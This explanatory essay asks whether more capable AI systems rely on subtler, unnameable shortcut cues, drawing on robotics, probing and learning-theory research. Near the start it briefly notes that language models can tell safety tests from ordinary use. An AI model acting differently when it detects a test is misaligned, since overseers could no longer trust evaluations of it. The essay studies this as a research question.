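# Do more capable AI systems rely on subtler cues that people cannot name?

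## Shortcuts, and the human lists meant to prevent them

Shortcut learning is a common failure of trained AI systems. A system gets the right answers in training by relying on a property that merely accompanied those answers, and it goes wrong when the property no longer accompanies them. Suppose engineers teach a household robot to fetch a mug by showing it the movement many times, always with a white mug. The robot may fail in a kitchen where the mug is red. *A faster way to teach a robot*, from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, gives the likely reason: the robot could have learned that all mugs are white, since it was never shown one of another color.

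People often guard against shortcuts by listing the cues an AI system should ignore. If colour is on the list for fetching a mug, engineers can train a robot on mugs of every colour. This works as long as people can name the irrelevant cues, but researchers disagree about whether it will keep working as AI systems improve. Some expect more capable systems to take fewer shortcuts, because they learn what a mug is. Others expect the shortcuts to become harder to find, because the systems pick up patterns that people do not notice or cannot put into words. The same dispute arises over language models that can tell a safety test from ordinary use (an ability called evaluation awareness), since testers also work from lists of signs that might give a test away.

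### What makes a cue a shortcut

A cue is any property of an input that carries information about the answer or the situation. In a robot's camera image of a mug, the cues include the mug's outline, its colour, its shadow and the table under it. The intended feature is the property the designers want the system to use, here the mug's shape. A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a cue that predicts the answer in training but fails when conditions change.

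Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the difference with a simple experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers tested it on pictures where location no longer predicted category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test drawn from the same source as the training pictures cannot separate these rules, however large the test is. The network also cannot work out from the pictures which rule people intended, so whether a rule counts as a shortcut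 depends partly on what people wanted the network to learn.

According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, a system can settle on a shortcut even when the intended rule is also available, because the shortcut is a correlation that is easier to learn in training.

An invariance is a statement that the output should not change when a given property of the input changes. "Reach for the mug in the same way whatever its colour" is an invariance. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) expresses the idea as

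P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the robot's action, u is the geometry and position of the object, and v is something like the texture of the background. In words: once you know u, knowing v as well tells you nothing more about what the robot will do. Every item on a human list of irrelevant cues amounts to one such equation, with the item in the place of v.

Robots still violate these equations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues retrained a large robot policy (the learned rule that turns a robot's observations into movements) on two batches of real demonstrations, each with its own camera viewpoint and instruction. When they gave the second batch's instruction from the first batch's viewpoint, the robot carried out the first batch's instruction, because it had tied the action to the viewpoint and ignored the words. *What Matters, When?*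 (2026) still lists changes in an object's appearance among the reasons such policies fail.

### Asking a person what does not matter

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) turned the list into a working procedure in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. Their example is a household robot that has encountered only ceramic and metal mugs and now has to handle a glass one, but the steps are the same for colour.

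The robot tries to fetch the red mug and fails. The user watches, then demonstrates once what the robot should have done. The system describes the scene as a set of visual concepts (which objects are present, and the colour and shape of each) and has an image editor that can change any of them. To explain the failure, it tries the possible edits, runs the unchanged policy on each edited scene, and compares the resulting actions with the user's. An edit succeeds if the policy's action stays within a small tolerance of the user's at every time step, and the system keeps the successful edit that changes the fewest concepts. If the robot succeeds once the mug is turned white, colour was probably the obstacle. The result is a counterfactual demonstration, in which the robot succeeds in the same scene with, typically, one concept changed.

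The user now sees the failure and the counterfactual and decides whether the concept should matter, which no amount of searching could settle. Most people will say that colour should not. But material may matter to a user who regards a glass vessel as a cup rather than a mug, and who wants the robot to leave it alone when asked for a mug.

If the answer is that the concept is irrelevant, the system augments the data by copying the single demonstration many times, changing the mug's colour in each copy but keeping the movements the same. It then retrains the policy on the enlarged set. Peng told MIT EECS that she did not want to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs. The system is meant to need only a demonstration with one mug and to be told that the mug's colour doesn't matter.

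To test whether users could write the list themselves, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot study with five people, using a simulated robot arm that puts objects on other objects. The participants had to pick out the concepts that mattered to a task, without counterfactuals to help them. None did better than chance. Two listed every concept because they were unsure how the concepts would affect the robot's behaviour. The other three listed too little. For a task such as putting an object "on the blue pan", they marked the colour of the goal but left out its shape. The goal in front of them was a pan, and it did not occur to them that another scene might have a blue object of another shape. The sample is tiny, but both errors are easy to recognise.

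The main study had 20 participants and collected 240 responses across three simulated environments. People identified the changed concept significantly more often when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw only the robot's behaviour. The gain was largest for the simulated arm, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours to consider. When a concept mattered to their assigned task, participants said so 79% of the time. Policies retrained on the better answers also learned more efficiently.

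That is good evidence that people can recognise an irrelevant concept when a system points it out, but weaker evidence that they can discover one themselves. The experimenters had explained the set of concepts to every participant beforehand, so the task was closer to choosing from a list. In some trials the researchers changed something that was not on the list, such as the location of the goal. The system then had no counterfactual to show, and the correct response was "none". For a cue that is not on the list, the method can at best establish that the cause is something else. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known family of concepts and an editor able to alter them, and that cluttered real scenes may provide neither.

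Later work has mostly changed who writes the list of features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024) uses language models to propose "human-meaningful features" that would explain a demonstration. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) also uses a language model to pick out what is relevant in a scene. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) moves to a real robot arm and addresses the opposite omission, where a person neglects something that matters. For instance, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to stay clear of a laptop. People tend to hold steady whatever they are attending to, so the system looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations and describes in a sentence what the person probably neglected.

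Twelve people tried three versions of this. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved what it learned by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The result got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when participants watched it act out its current behaviour. These changes are small, but the advantage of naming was statistically clear. However, the robot in this study always named the correct feature, and Merker and colleagues assume throughout that somebody has supplied a set of candidate features.

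### Three grades of unnameable cue

A cue is nameable if a person can perceive it and describe it well enough to put it on a list. For the list to work, the person must also think to include the cue. Each of these requirements can fail separately, and some failures are harder to fix than others. Invented examples based on the mug task can illustrate each one.

The mildest case is the *overlooked cue*. Suppose in every factory demonstration the mug stood a hand's width from the edge of the table, and the policy learned to close its gripper at that distance from the edge. In a home where the mug stands in the middle of the table, the gripper misses it. Anyone can see and name a table edge, but the user, asked what should not matter, mentions only the mug's colour and the tablecloth.

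*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar real case. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations it learned from, each movement appeared more often with one background colour. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. After the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data, the success rate rose to 84%. The researchers knew where to look because they had planted the correlation themselves. A user who didn't know about it might well examine the books and never consider the background colour.

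The *undescribed cue* is also in plain view, but no one has a phrase for it. Suppose the person who laid the tables for the demonstrations tended to place the plate, the kettle and the mug slightly closer together on the side where the mug's handle pointed. The policy could then infer the handle's direction from the spacing. The user can see every object and every gap between them, but may not know what to write on the list.

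Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) offer an explanation for such gaps in the language in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Words survive when people use them often, and people would rarely need a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table. They largely accept the objection that a concept without a word can still have a long description. But this objection is weaker for a list that people write, because someone must first think of the description. Similarly, an image editor with controls for colour and shape has no control for "the way this person lays a table".

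Still, people may eventually find words for cues they cannot name now. Hewitt and colleagues point to earlier research on AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Researchers extracted concepts from the program that were new to human players and taught them to four leading grandmasters. This took a dedicated research effort and some of the world's best players, which is much more than asking a robot's owner requires.

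An *imperceptible cue* is too faint for human senses to register. Suppose two cameras recorded the demonstrations, and the one that compressed its images more heavily happened to film the sessions in which the mug stood on the left. Compression leaves faint regularities in the pixel values. The policy could use these to decide which way to reach, but a person looking at the same images would not notice them. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues listed fine patterns "almost invisible to the human eye" among the shortcuts that researchers had discovered in image data.

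This last example also shows that perceiving and naming are separate abilities. Engineers have a name for image compression, and one who inspected the files could spot the difference between the cameras. So the grade of a cue depends on who is looking and what instruments they use. A cue's grade can also change if a measurement makes an imperceptible cue visible or a new term lets people name one they couldn't describe before.

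Language models also take shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) reviewed models that were mostly small by present standards. Some judged that two sentences contradicted each other largely because one contained a word such as "never" or "no". People found that cue, and it is easy to describe. But Du, He and colleagues caution that cleaning a dataset removes only the biases somebody has recognised, and that those left may include statistical patterns people find hard to identify.

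### Encoding is not reliance

Finding that the robot's network registers the compression trace would not be enough to show that the robot has taken a shortcut. A model encodes a cue when its internal activity contains information about the cue, whether or not the model uses that information. It relies on the cue only if the cue has a causal effect on its output, so reliance and encoding need different tests.

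The usual test for encoding is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's internal activity. Researchers run many images through the network, record the numbers that one of its layers computes, and look for a weighted sum of those numbers that separates, for example, red mugs from white ones. If the sum also works on new images, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining neural networks, notes that this information can be left over from an earlier stage of processing and have no effect on later stages.

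To test whether a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue, either in the input or inside the network, and see whether the output changes. One technique deletes the information that a probe has found and then measures the model's behaviour. The deletion has to remove all of the targeted information and leave unrelated information alone, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) explains.

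Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both kinds of test on a network that counts black shapes in simple images. They took an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. They transplanted the network's activity for a single shape, at a chosen layer, from one run into the other and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the activity at a shape's location with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting that activity did not change the count. In the middle layers, the probe read the total poorly, but the transplant changed the network's answer from one to two. A probe can therefore detect information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. The study tested one small network on artificial pictures, so it shows that these errors can happen but not how often they happen in large models.

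Probes and other detectors usually produce a score, and researchers commonly measure their quality by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is also common in medical testing. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen person with a disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A probe for red mugs with an AUROC of 0.9 would rank the red mug above the white one in nine out of ten such pairs. Because the AUROC measures only how well the probe separates the mugs, it would be the same whether or not colour affected the robot's grasp.

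### Detecting, relying and finding

The idea that more capable AI systems rely on subtler cues that people cannot name combines three claims: that more capable systems can detect fainter cues, that these cues have a greater effect on what the systems do, and that people cannot find them.

Detecting a cue, relying on it, and people being unable to name it are separate things, as the mug robot shows. A large network might encode the compression trace in detail without relying on it, and still direct the gripper by the mug's shape. A small network that can grasp only white mugs relies heavily on a cue that its owner could find in an afternoon by testing a few mugs of different colours. And a network might rely on a trace that no user would see but that an engineer could identify from the camera settings.

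Capability is what a model can do, while scale is the size of the model, its data and its training compute. Scale usually raises capability, but not always, so an experiment that compares a small model with a large one tests scale rather than capability. If the large model also trained on more varied data, that variety, more than size, might explain a drop in shortcuts.

Probes help test whether a system detects a cue, and interventions help test whether it relies on that cue. Showing that people cannot find the cue requires giving them a stated set of tools, letting them search, and recording that they fail. Attributing that failure to the system's capability also requires a comparison. The five participants in a pilot study by Peng and colleagues could not identify the concepts relevant to a simulated arm moving objects around a tabletop, even though every concept was a colour or a shape.

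## The case that scale makes shortcuts rarer

Some researchers expect shortcuts to fade as models and their training data grow. Their argument has three premises:

1. Over broad data, the intended feature predicts the right answer better than any shortcut does, because every shortcut fails somewhere.
2. Larger models can represent the intended feature, even when it is complicated.
3. Training favours the better predictor.

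If all of this is true, larger models trained on broader data should rely less on shortcuts.

The essay *Scaling Hypothesis* argues that networks with little data learn its superficial features, but that hard and varied problems can force them into "true learning". In a more detailed version of this argument, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the more tasks a model must do, the fewer internal representations are good enough for all of them. A robot that only ever fetches white mugs can identify them by colour, but one that also stacks mugs, pours into them and tells them from bowls needs to represent something closer to their shape. Larger models are also more likely to be able to learn the best representation, and Huh and colleagues suggested that they favour simple solutions more strongly.

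They therefore expected larger models to amplify the biases in their data less. This is a modest prediction, because the larger models would still reproduce those biases, only more accurately. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) contains a similar qualification. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. According to the essay, nothing can cheat that objective, since a perfect score means matching the text's actual distribution, but the model can still use surface correlations to make its predictions.

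### What five contradicting cases can do

Suppose a robot has to reach for a mug on the side where the handle is. It learns from 100 photographs, each marked with the correct side. In 95 of them a lamp stands on the same side as the handle, and in the other five it stands on the opposite side. The robot would get 95 photographs right if it went by the lamp and all 100 if it went by the handle.

Training usually works with probabilities, and penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A model that goes only by the lamp does best by giving the lamp's side a probability of 95%. Its average penalty is then

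−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

and the five contradicting photographs account for about three quarters of it. A model that goes by the handle can bring the penalty close to zero. If someone deletes those five photographs, the lamp and the handle predict equally well, and the claim that the intended feature is the better predictor fails. A larger model would not help, and neither would a million more photographs of the same kind. The robot policy that Xing, Luo and colleagues retrained in 2025 was in this position, since each camera viewpoint came with its own instruction.

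Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, showed how much a few examples that contradict a shortcut can matter. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set of about 393,000 pairs, sentences that shared most of their words usually did follow, so models could use word overlap as a shortcut. They then tested the models on pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists."

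A network trained from scratch scored 50% on this test, no better than guessing. The same network scored 62.5% after pretraining (general training on a large body of text), and the best model in the study, which was larger and had seen more text, reached 77%. The training set contained 727 pairs, less than 0.2% of the data, in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first but the second did not follow from it. As Tu and colleagues removed pairs of this kind, starting with those that overlapped most, the accuracy of most pretrained models fell almost to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. So pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare exceptions, but without the exceptions they still used the shortcut.

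The number of exceptions a model needs depends on the task. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases, using about 364,000 pairs, of which 247 contradicted the shortcut. On difficult test pairs the pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, about the same as a network without pretraining, and larger models did little better. These pairs were longer and differed in subtle ways, such as whether all dogs are smart and some dumb or the reverse. Exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. Ending training when ordinary accuracy levels off would therefore miss these later gains.

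These models were small by today's standards, but examples that contradict a shortcut still matter in newer systems. The book-pulling robot, for instance, improved after researchers rebalanced its demonstrations.

### Do large models come to represent the world alike?

If separately trained models become more alike as they improve, they may be learning structure in the world and relying less on accidents of their own training data. Huh and colleagues called the endpoint of this process a "platonic representation". Among 78 vision models, they found that the models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models on about a thousand Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions with the language model, and counted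 how many of the ten matched. The overlap grew as the language models got better at predicting text.

But the alignment score reached only 0.16, which means fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since found that model size alone can inflate the similarity scores behind this evidence. On some measures, models with wider layers look more alike even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers commonly report only the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and measured how much similarity remained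 by chance. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. The overlap between neighbours survived, so the models' representations seemed to match in which things are close together but not in how close they are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned comparisons based on nearest neighbours. When they enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, two models may share a neighbour because the pool contains nothing closer. In a large one, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to captions about the same car model. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.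 They also found that the gains from stronger language models level off among recent ones.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neither result settles the matter. The ten nearest items in a pool of millions are much closer than the ten nearest in a pool of a thousand, so the larger pool is a stricter test, which explains at least part of the drop. It may not explain all of it, since Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same type kept their agreement in the larger pool. The overall trend also disappeared partly because of how Gröger and colleagues corrected the best match across layers, according to Shi and colleagues. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether models converge on a shared overall geometry.

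What models converge on matters more for shortcuts than whether they converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus about its endpoint. Models can also converge on mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar errors, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. These results don't show that shortcuts caused the shared errors, but they do show that agreement between models is poor evidence that they have learned the intended feature.

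A network can encode a feature without relying on it. Two networks could represent the shape of a mug in the same way, and one of them could still use the position of a lamp to decide where to reach. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need an analysis of how models use their representations in tasks.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more general reason to expect models to learn human concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. For example, a photograph of a mug contains millions of pixel values, but "a mug with its handle on the left" predicts much of what a robot needs to know.

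*Natural Latents* (2025) gives formal conditions for such a summary. The summary has to account for the connection between separate observations, and each observation has to contain enough information to recover the summary. For example, knowing that a photograph shows a mug helps explain why its two halves fit together, and either half may be enough to recognise the mug. When a concept meets these conditions, two agents that describe the world differently can in principle translate it, although they still have to work out which words go with which concepts.

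This explains why models would learn about mugs, but not why they would ignore other regularities. The camera that took the photograph may also leave compression traces in both halves. You could then identify the camera from either half, and the camera would explain why the traces match. Information about the camera therefore seems to meet the same conditions as information about the mug.

*Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the systems. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that convergence is real but depends on the learners' design and training. For example, image classifiers and people agree that a picture shows an apple, but a change that people see as faint noise can make a classifier label it a toaster. In an experiment the essay describes, classifiers trained to give consistent answers for the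 same image at several resolutions were much harder to fool. The changes that still fooled them made sense to people, such as painting an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. If this account is right, more images and larger networks may not be enough to produce human-like concepts, because the design of the network matters too.

### When training prefers the shortcut anyway

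Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that training may not favour a perfect predictor over an imperfect one. They gave a simple linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) a stable feature that always matched the answer and a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time. After training on 1,000 cases, the model got all of them right, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test cases where the shortcut matched the answer only 10% of the time.

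The explanation involves each case's *margin*, the model's score for the correct answer. The margin is positive when the model is right, and larger when it is more confident. The usual training method keeps enlarging the margins even after the model gets every training case right. A linear model then moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which gives every case a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares.

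The 100 photographs can show why such a solution may favour the lamp. Suppose the lamp's signal is ten times as strong as the handle's, and each photograph also contains 300 random measurements that have nothing to do with the answer. The model could classify all the photographs in either of these ways:

- **By the handle.** A weight of 1 on the handle gives every photograph a margin of 1. The sum of squared weights is 1.
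- **By the lamp, with help from noise.** A weight of 0.3 on the lamp gives the 95 agreeing photographs a margin of 3 and the five others a margin of −3. To lift those five to 1, the model puts tiny weights on the random measurements, chosen to fit the peculiarities of the five photographs. These weights add about 5 × 4²/300 ≈ 0.27 to the sum of squares. With 0.09 for the lamp, the total is about 0.36.

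The lamp solution needs smaller weights, so the model learns it instead of the handle solution, even though the handle is a perfect predictor. The tiny weights on the random measurements barely affect the other 95 photographs, whose measurements are different. They don't help on new photographs either, so the model will rely on the lamp there.

The actual maximum-margin solution can mix all these inputs. Puli and colleagues proved that it will usually depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if there are enough training cases and enough noisy inputs, the shortcut's signal is strong enough, and fewer than a tenth of the training cases contradict the shortcut. The model does not have to be oversized. Theirs had 300 inputs and 1,000 training cases. They also saw similar behaviour in neural networks.

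Puli and colleagues' remedy is to make the margins equal. In the example, the handle gives all 100 photographs the same margin, while the lamp gives most of them a margin near 3 and those that contradict it a margin of 1. They changed the training penalty so that it falls as a margin grows towards a threshold and rises again beyond it. They proved that, in their linear setting with fewer inputs than training cases, a model with exactly equal margins uses only the stable feature.

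Puli and colleagues then tried four versions of this penalty on real images and text. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the type of bird. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handled worst. Ordinary training reached 71%, and the new penalties reached 76% to 81%. Accuracy also rose on tasks about hair colour and toxic comments. The penalties do not require anyone to name the shortcut, and they beat ordinary training even when the researchers tuned the models without information about it. Still, the best version got about a fifth of the pictures in its worst combination wrong, and each result is an average of only two training runs.

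### How broad the data must be

Defenders of scale can reply that broad data rarely contain perfect correlations. The dataset of sentence pairs that Tu and colleagues used supports this. It came out in 2017, two years before the test that exposed the overlap shortcut, and it already contained the 727 exceptions.

But exceptions to a shortcut don't guarantee that a model will learn the intended feature. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, about 100 of the 1,000 training cases contradicted the shortcut, and the model fitted them using noise. Defenders need to explain why a large pretrained model would learn the intended feature from its exceptions instead of memorising them. One plausible answer is that pretraining strengthens the model's signal for the intended feature. If the handle's signal were as strong as the lamp's, a weight of 0.1 would be enough, and the sum of squares would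 fall from 1 to 0.01. Using the handle would then require a much smaller sum of squares than using the lamp. This would fit Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained models learned from exceptions that other networks could not use.

The reply is weaker where the data are narrow. Huh and colleagues limited their argument to systems that perform many tasks, and accepted that special-purpose systems may depend on shortcuts. They also noted that robotics had not shown the same convergence as vision and language, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of data. The same problem can arise when engineers retrain a broadly pretrained model on a few hundred demonstrations from one laboratory. Even very broad data cannot reveal that a cue is a shortcut if the cue accompanies the right answer in every example.

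The argument also treats the intended feature and the shortcut as alternatives, but a model may predict best by using both the handle and the lamp if the handle is sometimes hidden.

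## The case that scale makes shortcuts subtler and harder to find

A shortcut can stay useful even after a model has learned the intended feature, just as the lamp still helps when the handle is hidden. Some researchers also suspect that powerful models succeed partly by using cues that people would struggle to recognise.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argued that the most accurate image classifiers "discover entirely novel—and often inscrutable—strategies". Faint, deliberate changes to an image can cause a classifier to make mistakes, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced to features that are "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*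 (2026) says of shortcuts in general, "Scaling up has not solved the problem."

The case consists of four arguments. Two are about training. A shortcut can reduce a model's errors even when the model also uses the intended feature, and many faint cues can add up to a strong signal. The other two are about people, who fix only the shortcuts they notice and whose senses do not improve as models do.

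### A shortcut can help even beside the intended feature

Suppose a plate hides the handle in one photograph out of ten, and the lamp stands on the handle's side 95% of the time, as before. A model that uses only the handle has to guess when the handle is hidden, so its average penalty is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069. If it uses the lamp in those photographs, the average falls to 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020. Training that minimises the penalty will therefore favour a model that uses both the handle and the lamp.

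If the handle is always visible, the lamp adds no information, and you might expect a model to ignore it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, showed that it often won't. They studied linear regression on inputs with two parts, such as a boat in the foreground and the blue background behind it. The answer depended only on the foreground and some random noise, but the background was correlated with the foreground. To measure reliance on the background, they kept it in place, swapped in an unrelated foreground such as a truck, and calculated

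C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)

where f is the model's output, x̃ is the new foreground, y is the background and g is the answer for the original picture. If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

The outcome depends on regularisation, which adds a term to the training penalty to discourage large weights. Bombari and Mondelli used ridge regularisation, where that term is λ times the sum of the squared weights. Developers use it because it often reduces errors on new cases when the training data are limited and noisy.

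Two inputs are enough to see the effect. Suppose the foreground and the background each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the answer equals the foreground. With unlimited data, the best weights are:

| λ | Weight on foreground | Weight on background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 |

At λ = 0.1 the model uses the background because it partly substitutes for the foreground, and two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight (0.58 instead of 1). At λ = 10 the model barely responds to either the foreground or the background.

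Bombari and Mondelli proved that the value of λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes λ for the best performance on data of the same kind will therefore get a model that relies on the background. The proof assumes normally distributed data, uncorrelated foreground inputs of equal variance, and many more training examples than inputs. In their experiments on photographs of boats and trucks, backgrounds that were easier to learn led to both more reliance on the background and lower test loss.

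They also analysed a model with far more parameters than training examples. It behaved like a linear model with some regularisation, even when they added none, so it could still rely on the background. This helps explain why big networks keep shortcuts. However, once the model is large enough, this built-in regularisation no longer depends on the number of parameters, and it weakens as the number of examples per input grows. The result gives no reason to expect an even larger model to rely on the background more.

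The analysis also doesn't suggest a shift towards subtle cues. It finds that models pick up a cue more readily when its variation is concentrated in a few simple patterns, as with a plain blue background. When Bombari and Mondelli evened out the background's variation, the models relied on the background less. The loss argument is therefore better at explaining why obvious shortcuts survive than why subtle ones would replace them.

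### Faint cues add up

A faint cue can matter if a model combines it with hundreds of others. To see how much they could contribute, suppose two cameras took equal numbers of photographs, and the task is to tell which camera took a given one. Any method amounts to choosing a set S of possible photographs and answering "camera A" whenever the photograph falls in S. If camera A produces a photograph in S with probability P(S), and camera B with probability Q(S), the accuracy is

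½P(S) + ½(1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½(P(S) − Q(S))

The largest possible value of P(S) − Q(S), over all choices of S, is the total variation distance (TV) between the cameras. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½TV, which is 50% if the two cameras produce identical photographs and 100% if their photographs never overlap. No model can exceed this limit, though a more capable one may get closer to it.

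Research on telling AI-written text from human writing uses the same mathematics. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that a detector's AUROC can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) adds that this limit rises as the detector sees more samples. With enough independent samples, TV approaches 1 unless the two sources are identical.

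Suppose each cue is a measurement that varies normally, and its average differs between the cameras by 0.1 standard deviations. If a model adds up n independent cues of this kind, the difference between the cameras grows to 0.1 × n, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √n. The combined separation is therefore

D = 0.1 × n / √n = 0.1 × √n

If you pick one photograph from each camera at random, the gap between their scores averages D and has a standard deviation of √2, since the two variances add. The AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive, which is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

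| Independent cues | Combined separation | Best accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 360 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.91 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 84% | 0.92 |

Each of these cues is nearly useless alone, but 400 together identify the camera 84% of the time. If developers find and delete 40 of them, the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.91. They would have to delete 300 to lower it to 0.76. Testing the cues one at a time would also be misleading, because removing any single cue makes almost no difference.

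Many faint cues together can even be more accurate than one obvious cue. For example, the 400 faint cues would be more accurate than a lamp that indicated the right camera 80% of the time. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describes a similar model with one strongly correlated feature and many weak ones, in which the average of the weak features predicts better than the strong one.

These figures depend heavily on the cues being independent, because correlated cues add less. If every pair of cues had a correlation of just 0.05 among photographs from the same camera, 400 cues would give an AUROC of 0.62, and adding more would not raise it further. Real compression traces probably share much of their variation, since one process produces them all. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes how to extend the detection limits to dependent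 samples by sorting them into groups that are independent of each other.

### Whether training picks up cues this faint

The calculation assumes that the model has already learned which measurements to add up and in which direction. Learning this takes many examples, and a single cue of 0.1 standard deviations lowers the average penalty only from 0.693 to about 0.692.

Suppose a developer has 1,600 photographs, half from each camera, and 100,000 useless measurements alongside the 400 useful ones. The developer keeps every measurement whose average differs between the cameras by at least two standard errors. About 200 of the useful measurements will pass, along with about 4,500 useless ones that differ by chance. *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding* (2008) describes when such selection can succeed and shows that it must fail when the useful features are too rare and weak. According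 to *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026), Jin proved in 2009 that classification can be impossible in a model with rare and weak useful features.

Defenders of the argument can answer that scale supplies the missing examples. With 10,000 photographs, the useful measurements would differ by about five standard errors on average. The developer could then raise the threshold to four standard errors. About 340 of the useful measurements would pass, along with only about six of the useless ones. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, found the same trade-off in a more complicated mathematical model. Strong features were detected first and weaker ones as the data increased, because the number of examples needed to detect a feature grew with the inverse square of its strength. A feature a tenth as strong required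 a hundred times as many examples.

Larger models can also retain features that smaller ones lose. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that has to learn many tasks at once. It defines a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's weight in that task, and proves that a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility. A larger network keeps those and adds the features with the next-highest utility.

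They then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, mixed with a few examples of an invented task. One task was to compare arbitrary tokens (the units of text a model reads) according to a hidden order. When the examples were rare, only the larger models learned the task. In small models, updates from the ordinary text tended to erase what the model had learned from one example before the next arrived.

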